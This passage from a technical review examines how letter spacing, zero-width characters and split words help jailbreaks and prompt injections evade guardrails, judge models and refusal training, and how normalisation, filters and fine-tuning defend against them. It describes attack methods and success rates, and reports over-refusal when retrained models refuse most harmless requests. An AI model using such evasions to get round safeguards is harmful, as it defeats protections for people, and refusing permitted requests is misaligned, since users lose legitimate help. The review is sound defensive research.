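Hackett and colleagues compared six guardrails, including Prompt Guard, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and two versions of a detector from the security company Protect AI. They used twelve methods to alter the characters in 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Two of the methods, letter spacing and inserting zero-width characters, are forms of separator obfuscation.

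### Averages over twelve alterations

Some attacks in the study evaded a guardrail every time, but the summary figures make it hard to tell how well separators work. The letter-spacing results appear only in charts, and the text gives only a range of 44 to 76% for zero-width characters. The miss rates for Protect AI's detectors are averages over all twelve alterations.

Protect AI's second version missed 20.26% of altered prompt injections on average, but it may have missed a far smaller share of those with spaced letters. Only two of the twelve techniques bypassed it heavily, and neither was letter spacing or zero-width insertion. If, hypothetically, those two had succeeded every time, they would account for 16.7 points of the average, and the other ten would have succeeded about 4.3% of the time on average.

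The effect of an alteration also depends on the guardrail. In an earlier test by Mindgard, where several of the researchers work, four types of character change cut Azure Prompt Shield's detection by 78.24% to 100%, while zero-width characters raised it by 12.32%. The classifier may have treated the invisible characters as a sign of an attack. If so, it might also flag harmless text that contains them.

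The first version of Protect AI's guardrail missed an average of 77.32% of altered injections, and the second missed 20.26%. The second version was also much better at detecting unaltered injections, so its lower miss rate doesn't show that it improved at handling altered text in particular.

**Prompt injections missed by Protect AI's detectors**

| Version | Plain text | Altered text, average | Difference |
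|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.69% | 77.32% | 15.63 points |
| Second | 15.85% | 20.26% | 4.41 points |

If both columns are shares of the same set of injections, the versions were already 46 points apart on plain text, about four fifths of the 57-point gap on altered text. The second version also lost a smaller share of its plain-text detections when the text was altered, about 5% compared with about 41% for the first.

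The study compared finished products, so it cannot show what caused the improvement. Protect AI may have used more training data, different data or different settings, any of which might improve results on both plain and altered text. Finding the cause would require training the same model with and without altered examples while keeping everything else fixed.

As in the Prompt Guard audit, a missed detection does not show that the model behind the guardrail gave a harmful answer. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure how the alterations affected that model's answers.

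### Language models as judges

Some developers use a language model, often called a judge, as the guardrail and ask it whether a text is harmful. A judge might handle broken words better than a small classifier like Prompt Guard because it has usually been trained on far more text, but tests on an earlier generation of models gave mixed results.

*Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025; first released in 2024) split words in 1,432 harmful texts and measured how many were still flagged by eight judge models. Four were open models trained for safety checks, and four were general commercial models.

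**Harmful texts flagged by each judge**

| Judge | Plain text | Words split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The average for the four open judges fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. None of the commercial models flagged fewer texts after the split. Wei and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen similar texts in training.

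They attribute the open judges' drop to token segmentation bias, their term for the way a split produces unfamiliar tokens that can change a judge's verdict on the whole text. To test this, they used a separate, smaller model to measure how much a split changed the text's embedding. Llama Guard tended to give lower probabilities of "unsafe" where the change was larger. This supports the explanation, but it is a correlation, and the embeddings came from a different model. A shortage of split words in the judge's training data could produce the same pattern, as it could for Prompt Guard.

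The share of texts that GPT-3.5 flagged rose by 20.6 points after the words were split. The model may have detected more of the harm, or it may have become more likely to flag any text with broken words. Every text in the test was harmful, so distinguishing these explanations would have required splitting words in harmless texts as well.

Inserting emojis inside words lowered the open judges' average further, to 41.3%. Emojis have their own meaning, so this figure reflects the effects of both splitting the words and adding the symbols.

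The judges in this test were meant to check a chatbot's answers. The researchers altered most of these texts themselves, but an attacker cannot edit a chatbot's answers and would have to get the chatbot to write that way.

Wei and colleagues also give one example in which cleaning the text failed. They asked GPT-3.5 to remove unnecessary symbols from a harmful text before the judge read it, but GPT-3.5 turned the text into something harmless, and the judge passed it. A system that then showed the user the original would have let the harmful text through.

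### Newer judges and zero-width spaces

The judges in that comparison are now several generations old. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, three GLM models and Jev, a TypeSafe AI product. The developer sets questions for Jev in advance, such as whether a message asks for help breaking the law, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer rather than text. Some tests also included Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

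Only one of the fifty attack variants used separators, putting a zero-width space between every two characters of a request. The researchers tried it on Jev and the five language models, but not on Llama Guard 3 or Prompt Guard 2. They counted an attack as successful when a judge passed a harmful request that it had flagged in plain form, regardless of how a chatbot might have answered.

The paper charts the zero-width results but does not discuss them separately. For the four character-level changes and encodings, it reports that the highest attack success rates against Jev were 10% for Base64 and 9% for digits in place of letters, so the rate for zero-width spaces was at most 9%. Jev had flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests in plain form, so zero-width spaces got at most about seven of those past it.

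Small differences between the judges may be due to chance. When Li and colleagues sent the same plain requests again, the language models changed their decisions on 4.8 to 8.6% of them, and Jev on 1.0%. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time against one of the language models may therefore have had no effect.

Jev also raised the most false alarms, flagging 27 of 100 harmless requests, while the language models flagged between 9 and 17. These requests were in ordinary spelling, so the rates do not measure how often a judge would flag harmless text containing zero-width spaces.

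Li and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who sees how the judge responds and adjusts the next attempt. Their automated search got 5 of 50 requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. The search added sentences to the requests but never changed their spelling, so resistance to an attacker who varies the separators remains untested.

The study also confirms that repeating the 2024 audit on Prompt Guard 2 would show little about letter spacing, because even in ordinary spelling the larger version flagged only 16% of the harmful requests and the smaller version 8%.

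### Training a guardrail on altered text

Gröndahl and colleagues had shown that word-based hate-speech classifiers could regain most of their accuracy after training on split words. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, applied the idea to a guardrail for Russian and English. Their model is small, with about 0.6 billion parameters, and answers only "safe" or "unsafe". The team made 38,729 of the 464,092 training texts by altering harmful and harmless texts in eight ways, including 6,474 with random symbols inserted and 6,479 with zero-width characters.

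Altering the harmless texts as well helps prevent false alarms. If only harmful training texts had stray symbols, the model could learn to flag the symbols regardless of the words around them.

Symbol insertion was the closest alteration to separator obfuscation in the evaluation, which used Russian requests. The guardrail missed 9.9% of the harmful requests with inserted symbols, compared with 4.1% of the same requests in plain form. It flagged 8.4% of the altered harmless requests and 5.3% of their plain versions. That is roughly 20 more misses among 345 harmful requests and 14 more false alarms among 450 harmless ones. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 1.6% on plain requests, but that figure comes from a larger set of 4,234, so comparing it with the 8.4% would overstate the effect of the symbols.

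The error rates are fairly low, but Oblakov and colleagues did not train a version without symbol insertion, so it is unclear how much that training helped. They came closer to such a test with Russian typed on a keyboard set to English. When they removed those examples from the training of an earlier version, its miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%.

The training examples also had to match the test closely. One earlier version learned a keyboard conversion that differed from the test's in six letters, and it missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. The released version, trained on the corrected conversion and a different mix of altered texts, missed 12.5%. A guardrail trained on dots between letters might also do worse on hyphens, though the paper does not test this.

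Oblakov and colleagues compared their model with 34 others and reported detailed error rates for fifteen models in total. The altered requests combine eight alterations, only one of which inserts symbols, so the figures below again don't isolate the effect of separators.

**Errors on Russian requests**

| Guardrail | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, plain | Harmless flagged, altered |
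|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest altered harmful requests of the fifteen guardrails, but it had one of the highest false-alarm rates on altered text, and only Llama Guard 4's was clearly higher. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed slightly more harmful requests and flagged far fewer harmless ones, though it is over ten times as large and took about ten times as long per request. The comparison favours HiveTraceGuard-Pro because its developers wrote the requests, used them during development and trained the model on five of the eight alterations.

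Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests after they were altered, which would look like an improvement in a test that counted only misses, but its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%. Some of that rise may come from differences between the sets of harmless requests, but the pattern suggests that the model became more likely to flag altered text in general.

Oblakov and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried to improve their own model. Over six more rounds of added data and one change of training method, versions that caught more altered harmful requests repeatedly flagged more altered harmless ones, and versions that flagged fewer harmless ones missed more harmful ones. One round meant to reduce false alarms lowered their rate on keyboard-converted text from 26.2% to 22.2%, but misses on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and they discarded that version. All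 these models were the same size, so a larger one might avoid the trade-off.

The evaluation has two gaps that matter for separators. It contains no text with zero-width characters, although the model was trained on thousands of such examples. It also includes no adaptive attacks. The published error rates come from alterations the team chose in advance, but the model is free to download, so an attacker could try different separators on a private copy.

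## Why a model may answer a broken-up request

When a guardrail misses a broken-up request, the model behind it may still refuse, which it learns to do late in training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text that includes typing errors and careless spacing. In the next stage, alignment, developers train it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

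In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li and colleagues argue that broken-up requests exploit the difference between pre-training and safety training. A model learns to read messy text in pre-training, but almost all the harmful requests it learns to refuse are cleanly written. It may therefore understand a request with split words without having learned to refuse it. This is a more specific version of what NIST calls mismatched generalisation. The team tested the idea on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

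### The logit gap

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Each extra point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely. Li and colleagues look at the scores for the first token of the answer, because refusals and helpful answers tend to begin differently. They define the logit gap as follows:

gap = max logit(*r*) − max logit(*a*)

Here *r* stands for tokens that often begin a refusal ("I", "Sorry", "As", "No", "Unfortunately" and "cannot"), and *a* for tokens that often begin a helpful answer ("Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step"). Only the highest score in each group counts.

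In an invented example, the highest score in the first group is 21, for "I", and the highest in the second is 16, for "Here". The gap is 5, so the refusal opening is about 150 times as likely as the helpful one. If spaces inside the request changed the scores to 14 and 17, the gap would be −3, and the helpful opening would be about 20 times as likely as the refusal. Li and colleagues treat a positive gap as a refusal and a change from positive to negative as a flip.

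The gap covers only the first token, and "I" can begin "I can help" as well as "I can't help". To test how well the gap predicts refusals, the team compared it with the full answers of four models to 100 harmful requests each. The models refused none of the requests with a negative gap and 94% of those with a gap above 20. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the larger gap 84% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The gap predicted refusals much better for some models than for others, with a figure of 98% for Llama-3.1-8B but only 66% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

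### Understanding without refusing

If the explanation is right, models should understand many split words. Their refusals should come from alignment training, and the examples used in that training should contain few split words.

To test whether models understand broken-up words, Li and colleagues gave each model 20 safety-related ones, without a surrounding request, and asked what each word referred to. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered 60% of them, Llama-3.1-8B 45%, Mistral-7B 40%, Qwen-3-4B 35% and Gemma-3-4B 30%. The models might recover more words from a full request, which provides context.

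Models do better still when the text stays the same and only the tokens change. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks with ordinary text split into unusual tokens. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance when the split was random, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Stronger models tended to lose less. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes this ability to models recovering the whole word internally. None of these texts contained separators, which add tokens of their own, so models may keep less of their performance on a word like "g.a.r.d.e.n".

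Alignment creates most of the refusal signal. Li and colleagues compared three of the models with their base versions, which had been pre-trained but not aligned. On 50 harmful requests, the average gap rose from 1.6 in the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B to 13.6 in the aligned one, from 1.8 to 15.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.6 to 9.0 in Mistral-7B. A gap of 1.6 makes the refusal opening about five times as likely as the helpful one, and a gap of 13.6 makes it about 800,000 times as likely.

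The team takes this comparison as evidence against the rival explanation that unfamiliar tokens have weaker associations in the pre-trained model, but the comparison does not fully rule it out. Alignment builds on what the model learned in pre-training, so a refusal learned for "garden" could still be weak for "gar den" because the model has weaker associations for the pieces.

Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and found no deliberately broken-up prompts. The companies behind the five models do not publish their own alignment data, which may differ. The scan looked for inserted spaces, digits in place of letters and mixed capitals, but not for dots, hyphens or invisible characters. In a test on prompts with added spaces, it caught all of those with ten spaces, 53% of those with six and 30% of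 those with three, so the datasets could still contain some lightly split prompts. Li and colleagues argue that effective attacks use at least ten spaces, but one of their own examples worked with eight.

Further tests suggest that the cause is the splitting of words, and not just the odd appearance of the text. On Qwen-3-4B, inserting a space changed the gap by 1.07 points on average. Eight kinds of Unicode change that added tokens beside the important words, without splitting them, changed it by only 0.48 points.

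The researchers also looked for the signal inside the models. These models process text through 28 to 36 layers, each of which adjusts the scores. Most layers pushed towards a helpful answer, but a few in about the last third pushed towards refusal strongly enough to outweigh them. To find where broken words had their effect, the researchers ran the broken version of a request and replaced the model's internal values, one layer at a time, with those from the plain version. In Qwen-3-4B, the best single layer, layer 19 of 36, restored 38% of the lost gap, give or take 21 percentage points. That layer comes well before the ones that produce the refusal, so the broken words probably disrupt the model's processing before it reaches those later layers.

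### The same text in different tokens

Adversarial tokenisation is separate evidence that tokens alone can affect refusal. A tokeniser normally splits a text the same way every time, but other token sequences can spell the same text. In the invented merge table, the single token `garden` and the pair `gar` and `den` both spell "garden". Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that some unusual sequences led models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The characters in each request did not change, so the text's appearance could not explain the different response.

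Geh and colleagues explain the result much as Li and colleagues do. Pre-training uses so much text that a model learns to connect many different token sequences with the same meaning, while alignment uses too little text to extend refusal to all of them.

Text normalisation cannot undo this method, because nothing in the text needs repair. The attacker must give the model tokens directly, so a service can block the method by accepting only text, or by turning the tokens back into text and running its own tokeniser on it. Neither step stops someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

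### From a flipped signal to a harmful answer

Li and colleagues tested added spaces on 50 harmful requests. They placed the spaces using an optimisation designed to lower the gap, which flipped the first-token signal on 80 to 100% of the requests that each model had initially refused. These rates show what a deliberate search can achieve when it can read the model's scores, but they are weak evidence about spaces that a user adds by hand.

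A flip also does not guarantee a harmful answer. For four of the models, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, to judge the answers that followed.

**What happened after optimised spaces**

| Model | Refused at first | Flipped | Answers judged | Clearly harmful | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 | 39 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
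| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 | 41 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 | 41 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 | none | – | – | – |

Of the 167 answers, 30 (18%) were clearly harmful and 50 (30%) were partly harmful. The paper's abstract combines these as 48% "genuinely harmful", although the judge was told to use "partial" only for answers with significant caveats. The clearly harmful answers come to 16% of all 189 requests that the four models initially refused.

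The judge classed the remaining 87 answers as not harmful, a category that covered late refusals, general information and answers to a different question. A model can begin helpfully because it has misread the request. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen-3-4B replied that the text was unclear and seemed to contain a typing error.

Random spaces were much weaker, flipping the signal on Qwen-3-4B 29% of the time, compared with 86% for optimised ones. Only 3 of the 41 judged flips on that model had led to a clearly harmful answer. If random flips did so equally often, about 2% of requests would get a clearly harmful answer. In a separate test of 200 harmful requests on the same model, inserting spaces led to one such answer (0.5%), which fits this estimate. None of these tests used full letter spacing, which separates every letter and might make a request either harder to read or harder to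 refuse.

### Repeated attempts

In a Best-of-N attack, an attacker makes the same request N times with random surface changes and succeeds if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Even a small *p* can therefore produce a high Best-of-N rate. In a test reported in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), Llama 3 8B received 5,000 altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests, and 26,946 of the 795,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. At that rate, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time, and at least one of 100 about 97% of the time. But some requests are easier than others. A few may account for many of the successes while others fail thousands of times, so the formula overstates how quickly the rate rises.

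*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that retries a request with shuffled letters, random capitals and altered characters, but without inserted separators. With 100 attempts per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests and GPT-4o to 50%. With 10,000 attempts, the rates were 78% and 89%.

Many of the successes depended on luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again at the same setting, the prompts worked from 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a single success is weak evidence that a prompt works reliably. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law to predict how success grows with more attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success on mid-sized open models does not follow a fixed power law.

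Li and colleagues used Best-of-N to test whether it matters which word is altered. They altered one word per attempt, either safety-related or neutral, and counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. After up to 200 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had failed to refuse 40.9% of requests when the altered word was safety-related and 13.3% when it was neutral. Five other models showed the same pattern. But when a judge assessed the content of the answers, altering safety-related words led to more harm on only four of the six models, so the effect on harm is less certain than the effect on refusal.

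### Training models on broken-up requests

If alignment data lacks broken-up requests, the obvious remedy is to add some. Li and colleagues inserted spaces and made other character changes in half of the harmful prompts in their training data, paired them with refusals, and fine-tuned the five models. They then attacked each model with up to 200 random variants of each of 200 harmful requests, and measured over-refusal on 250 harmless requests.

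**Fine-tuning on examples of refusals, including broken-up requests**

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 32.4% |

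Attacks succeeded much less often on Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Those requests used ordinary spelling, so the models had become more likely to refuse in general. The other three models also refused more harmless requests, with little or no gain in safety.

Most of Llama's protection seems to have come from extra training in refusal of any kind, with the broken-up examples themselves adding little. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it only on refusals of cleanly written requests, the share of refusals that optimised spaces could flip fell by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 after training on broken-up requests. Over-refusal rose to 67.6%, almost the same level as with broken-up requests.

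This result weakens the training-data explanation but does not disprove it. The researchers conclude that the missing examples are "necessary but not sufficient" for a repair, though the comparison on Llama gives little support for "necessary". However, their fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and more extensive training might work better. They also describe altering only the harmful prompts, whereas Oblakov and colleagues altered harmless texts too, to prevent false alarms.

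Another kind of fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same request. It left over-refusal almost unchanged but gave no reliable protection. Attack success on Mistral fell from 35% to 28%, but it ranged from 20% to 37% in four repeat training runs with fewer examples.

### Filtering and reasoning

A separate filter did better than either kind of training. Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail from Meta, in front of two of the models. Attack success fell from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral, while over-refusal rose by only 0.8 percentage points on each.

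The filter flagged about 95% of inputs. With 200 variants of each request, a few would usually get past it, and the model then had to refuse them. The two safeguards together were evidently much stronger than the model alone. The attack mixed inserted spaces with other changes, so the result does not show how well Llama Guard 3 handles separators alone. An earlier version of Llama Guard flagged noticeably fewer harmful texts after Wei and colleagues split the words in them.

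Adding a standing instruction to behave responsibly cut attack success on Llama to 11%, about as far as the filter did, but it was less selective, raising over-refusal from 7.2% to 25.6%. Cleaning the input before the model read it restored most refusals when the prompt had altered capitalisation, but almost none when it had spaces inside words.

Some models can also reason step by step before they answer, so they may put the words back together first. With reasoning switched on, attack success on Qwen-3-4B fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, or from 11 to 3 of 200 requests. Li and colleagues read 154 of the model's reasoning texts and found explicit safety reasoning behind 99% of the refusals. In one example, the model wrote out the intended word, identified the danger and refused. Without reasoning, it had treated the same text as a typing error and partly answered.

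Reasoning helped less consistently in models that don't have it built in. The researchers instructed two such models, Mistral and Llama, to analyse each of 50 altered requests before answering. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%, a change of three requests that may be chance. Even built-in reasoning is not a complete defence, since the 2025 conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the method also worked on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

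### How far the results extend

The harm figures from Li and colleagues depend on which model judges the answers. When three judges labelled the same Llama answers, their estimates of attack success differed by up to 18 points. In all three sets of labels, the filter and the training on refusals worked much better than preference training, so the large differences are fairly reliable, but smaller ones, such as Mistral's fall from 35.0% to 30.5%, are not. No human checked the judges, and the main judge was given only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could have missed harm that came later.

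All the requests were in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that how well a model copes with unusual tokens varies by language. Qwen's tokeniser already cuts Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages into pieces nearly as small as single characters. Separators would break few long tokens in those languages, so the contrast between clean and broken-up text might be much smaller.

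The models in the study were also small, except for Qwen-2.5-72B, which was included in the one-word test. Altering safety-related words reduced its refusals more than altering neutral words did, but there was no corresponding increase in answers judged harmful.

More recent evidence suggests that fixed disguises seldom work on the strongest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, each altered in six set ways, including encodings, ciphers, splitting the request into parts, and framings such as role-play. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, at least four of five judge models confirmed a harmful answer in 80 on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). These successes came from at most about 1% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

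Those rates are far below the ones for small open models, but the test methods also differed. Franco did not test letter spacing, and applied each fixed alteration once per request instead of trying hundreds of random variants.

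## What text normalisation restores and what it misses

Unlike training and filtering, text normalisation puts a broken-up word back together, so that a guardrail or model that knows mainly ordinary spelling can recognise it. This can work because separators don't change the letters or their order. For example, the word "garden" has five gaps between its letters. If each gap is empty or contains a single space, dot, hyphen or underscore, the word has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible forms, and deleting those four characters turns all of them into "garden".

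A normaliser can fail to merge forms of the same word, for example if it removes dots but not hyphens. It can also merge words with different meanings, such as "re-sign" and "resign", by removing the hyphen. Stronger rules repair more broken words but also damage more ordinary text.

### Four common rules

NFKC replaces variants of a character with the plain version. It turns full-width letters, which are as wide as a Chinese character, into ordinary letters. It also turns non-breaking spaces into ordinary ones, so "garden" with a non-breaking space in the middle becomes "gar den". The word is still split, but later rules have fewer kinds of space to look for. NFKC leaves dots, underscores and tabs unchanged. It also leaves zero-width spaces, because Unicode defines no plain equivalent for them.

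Removing zero-width characters needs its own rule. A rule that removes only the zero-width space will miss many other invisible characters, such as joiners, which control how neighbouring letters connect, and the soft hyphen, which appears only where a line breaks.

Whitespace collapse replaces each run of spaces, tabs or line breaks with one ordinary space. This restores normal spacing between words but doesn't rejoin a split word, so "garden" written with a wide gap in the middle becomes "gar den".

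The rule that repairs letter spacing finds runs of single letters with separators between them and deletes the separators. A minimum length of three or four letters prevents it from joining pairs that occur in ordinary text, such as "B a" in "plan B a day early".

The joining rule must specify which characters count as separators. Programmers often use a ready-made pattern for "non-word characters", but in most programming languages the underscore counts as a word character, along with letters and digits. Deleting non-word characters therefore repairs "g.a.r.d.e.n" and "g-a-r-d-e-n" but not "g_a_r_d_e_n". Deleting them from a whole sentence also removes the spaces between words.

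A rule can also miss separators because of how it moves through the text. Suppose it finds a letter, a dot and another letter, deletes the dot, and continues its search after the second letter. In "g.a.r.d.e.n" it joins *g* to *a* but skips the next dot, because it has already passed the *a* before it. The result is "ga.rd.en", and only a second pass produces "garden". A normaliser can avoid this by repeating its rules until the text stops changing.

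**What the four rules do to altered forms of "garden"**

| Altered form | Result |
|---|---|
| Full-width letters | NFKC repairs the word |
| Zero-width space between letters | Removing zero-width characters repairs the word |
| Non-breaking space after every letter | NFKC makes the spaces ordinary, then joining repairs the word |
| `g a r d e n` | Joining repairs the word |
| `g_a_r_d_e_n` | Joining repairs the word if the rule includes underscores |
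| `gar den` | No rule changes it |

### The order of the rules

NFKC should come before joining if the joining rule recognises only ordinary spaces. Whitespace collapse should usually come after joining, because the width of a gap can show where a word ends. The next table uses ␣ for each space, with one between letters and three between words.

**Two orders for the same rules**

| Step | Collapse, then join | Join, then collapse |
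|---|---|---|
| Typed text | `t␣h␣e␣␣␣g␣a␣r␣d␣e␣n` | `t␣h␣e␣␣␣g␣a␣r␣d␣e␣n` |
| After one rule | `t␣h␣e␣g␣a␣r␣d␣e␣n` | `the␣␣␣garden` |
| After both rules | `thegarden` | `the␣garden` |

Collapsing the spaces first makes all the gaps the same width, so the joining rule can't detect where "the" ends. Joining first works here because the rule joins letters only across single spaces. It would fail if a writer put two spaces between letters and four between words. A more flexible rule would compare the gaps within a passage and treat the narrower ones as lying inside words.

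Unicode classes tabs and line breaks as control characters, so a normaliser that deletes all control characters before it collapses whitespace will join the last word of one line to the first word of the next.

### Finding word boundaries

When all the gaps have the same width, as in a sentence with one space after every letter, the program has to work out the word boundaries from the letters, a task called word segmentation. The number of ways to split the text doubles with each extra letter, as Carlson recognised with spam, so the seven letters of "n o w h e r e" can be split in 64 ways.

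Dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by storing the answers to shorter ones, avoids checking every reading in full. Let P(*w*) be the share of all words in ordinary text that are the word *w*, or zero if *w* is not in the dictionary. Let B(*i*) be the probability of the best reading of the first *i* letters. Then:

B(0) = 1

B(*i*) = the largest value of B(*j*) × P(letters *j* + 1 to *i*), for *j* from 0 to *i* − 1

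For the first *i* letters, the formula tries every possible starting point for the last word and multiplies that word's probability by the best result for the letters before it. The program records which starting point gave the highest product, and at the end it follows those records back to recover the words. For *n* letters, it looks up at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pieces, which is 28 for seven letters and 465 for thirty.

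Suppose the dictionary contains only five words. In this invented example, "no" appears 2,000 times in every million words of text, "now" 1,000, "where" 600, "here" 500 and "nowhere" 20.

**Segmenting "nowhere"**

| Letters read | Possible readings | B(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | none | 0 |
| `no` | "no" | 0.002 |
| `now` | "now" | 0.001 |
| `nowh`, `nowhe`, `nowher` | none | 0 |
| `nowhere` | "nowhere" (0.00002), "no where" (0.0000012), "now here" (0.0000005) | 0.00002 |

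The program chooses "nowhere" because it is 40 times as probable as "now here". It always makes this choice, even when the writer meant "now here", because the formula doesn't include the surrounding words. A more elaborate model uses the probability of each word given the word before it. If "here" follows 3% of all uses of "now", "now here" has a probability of 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003, which is higher than that of "nowhere". A filter could also check both readings.

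### Why "gar den" is difficult

The simple rules don't repair "gar den" because it has no special characters for NFKC or zero-width removal to change, no run of spaces to collapse and no single letters to join. A segmenter that treats existing spaces as word boundaries will also leave it unchanged, since "gar" and "den" are both words.

To repair a word split by an inserted space, a program has to allow for the space being wrong. It could delete every space and segment the text again, but if it scores each segmentation by multiplying the probabilities of its words, it will favour long words, because each additional word multiplies the score by another small number. Ordinary text such as "to get her" would then become "together".

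One compromise is to penalise each deleted space, much as Lee and Ng's spam program gave stray spaces a low probability. The next table divides the score by 1,000 for each deleted space. It uses the invented frequencies from the discussion of that program, plus "to" at 25,000 per million words, "her" at 2,000 and "together" at 200.

**Joining words with a penalty for each deleted space**

| Typed text | Probability as typed | Joined, no penalty | Joined, with penalty | Choice with penalty |
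|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gar den` | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | `garden` |
| `for get` | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | `for get` |
| `to get her` | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 billion | `to get her` |

With this penalty, normalisation leaves "to get her" unchanged and still joins "gar den" into "garden", but it also fails to rejoin "for get" when the writer has split "forget". A lower penalty would repair that word but damage more ordinary phrases.

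The penalty causes a different error in letter-spaced text. Reading "n o w h e r e" as "nowhere" deletes six spaces, and reading it as "now here" deletes five. With the penalty, "now here" becomes 25 times as probable as "nowhere", only because it keeps one more space. The program should drop the penalty wherever a space follows every letter, since those spaces don't indicate word boundaries.

### Tests with invisible characters and extra spaces

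Normalisation has worked best in tests where each change had one obvious repair. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested it on nine detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Changes to characters can mislead these detectors, as they can mislead jailbreak detectors. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of unaltered human documents. They altered the documents, normalised them, and counted how many of the AI-written ones the detector still flagged.

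The basic cleaning removed zero-width characters, replaced letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and applied NFKC. Inserting zero-width characters had left the documents with no three-character sequences in common with the originals, but cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters that were in the originals. After cleaning, all nine detectors returned to their normal detection rates.

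Cleaning also cut one detector's false positive rate on human documents containing zero-width characters from 98.5% to 1.0%. Invisible characters can enter a text without intent to deceive, so a filter that reacts to them may penalise harmless users.

Another test added extra spaces between words. The next table shows results for five of the nine detectors. The last two columns give each detector's detection rate after cleaning as a percentage of its rate on unaltered text.

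**Detection of AI-written text after extra spaces between words**

| Detector | AI documents flagged, unaltered | Restored by basic cleaning | Restored with whitespace collapse added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 84% | 99% |
| Lastde | 41% | 92% | 99% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38% | 23% | 99% |
| RADAR | 24% | 56% | 100% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 0% | 90% |

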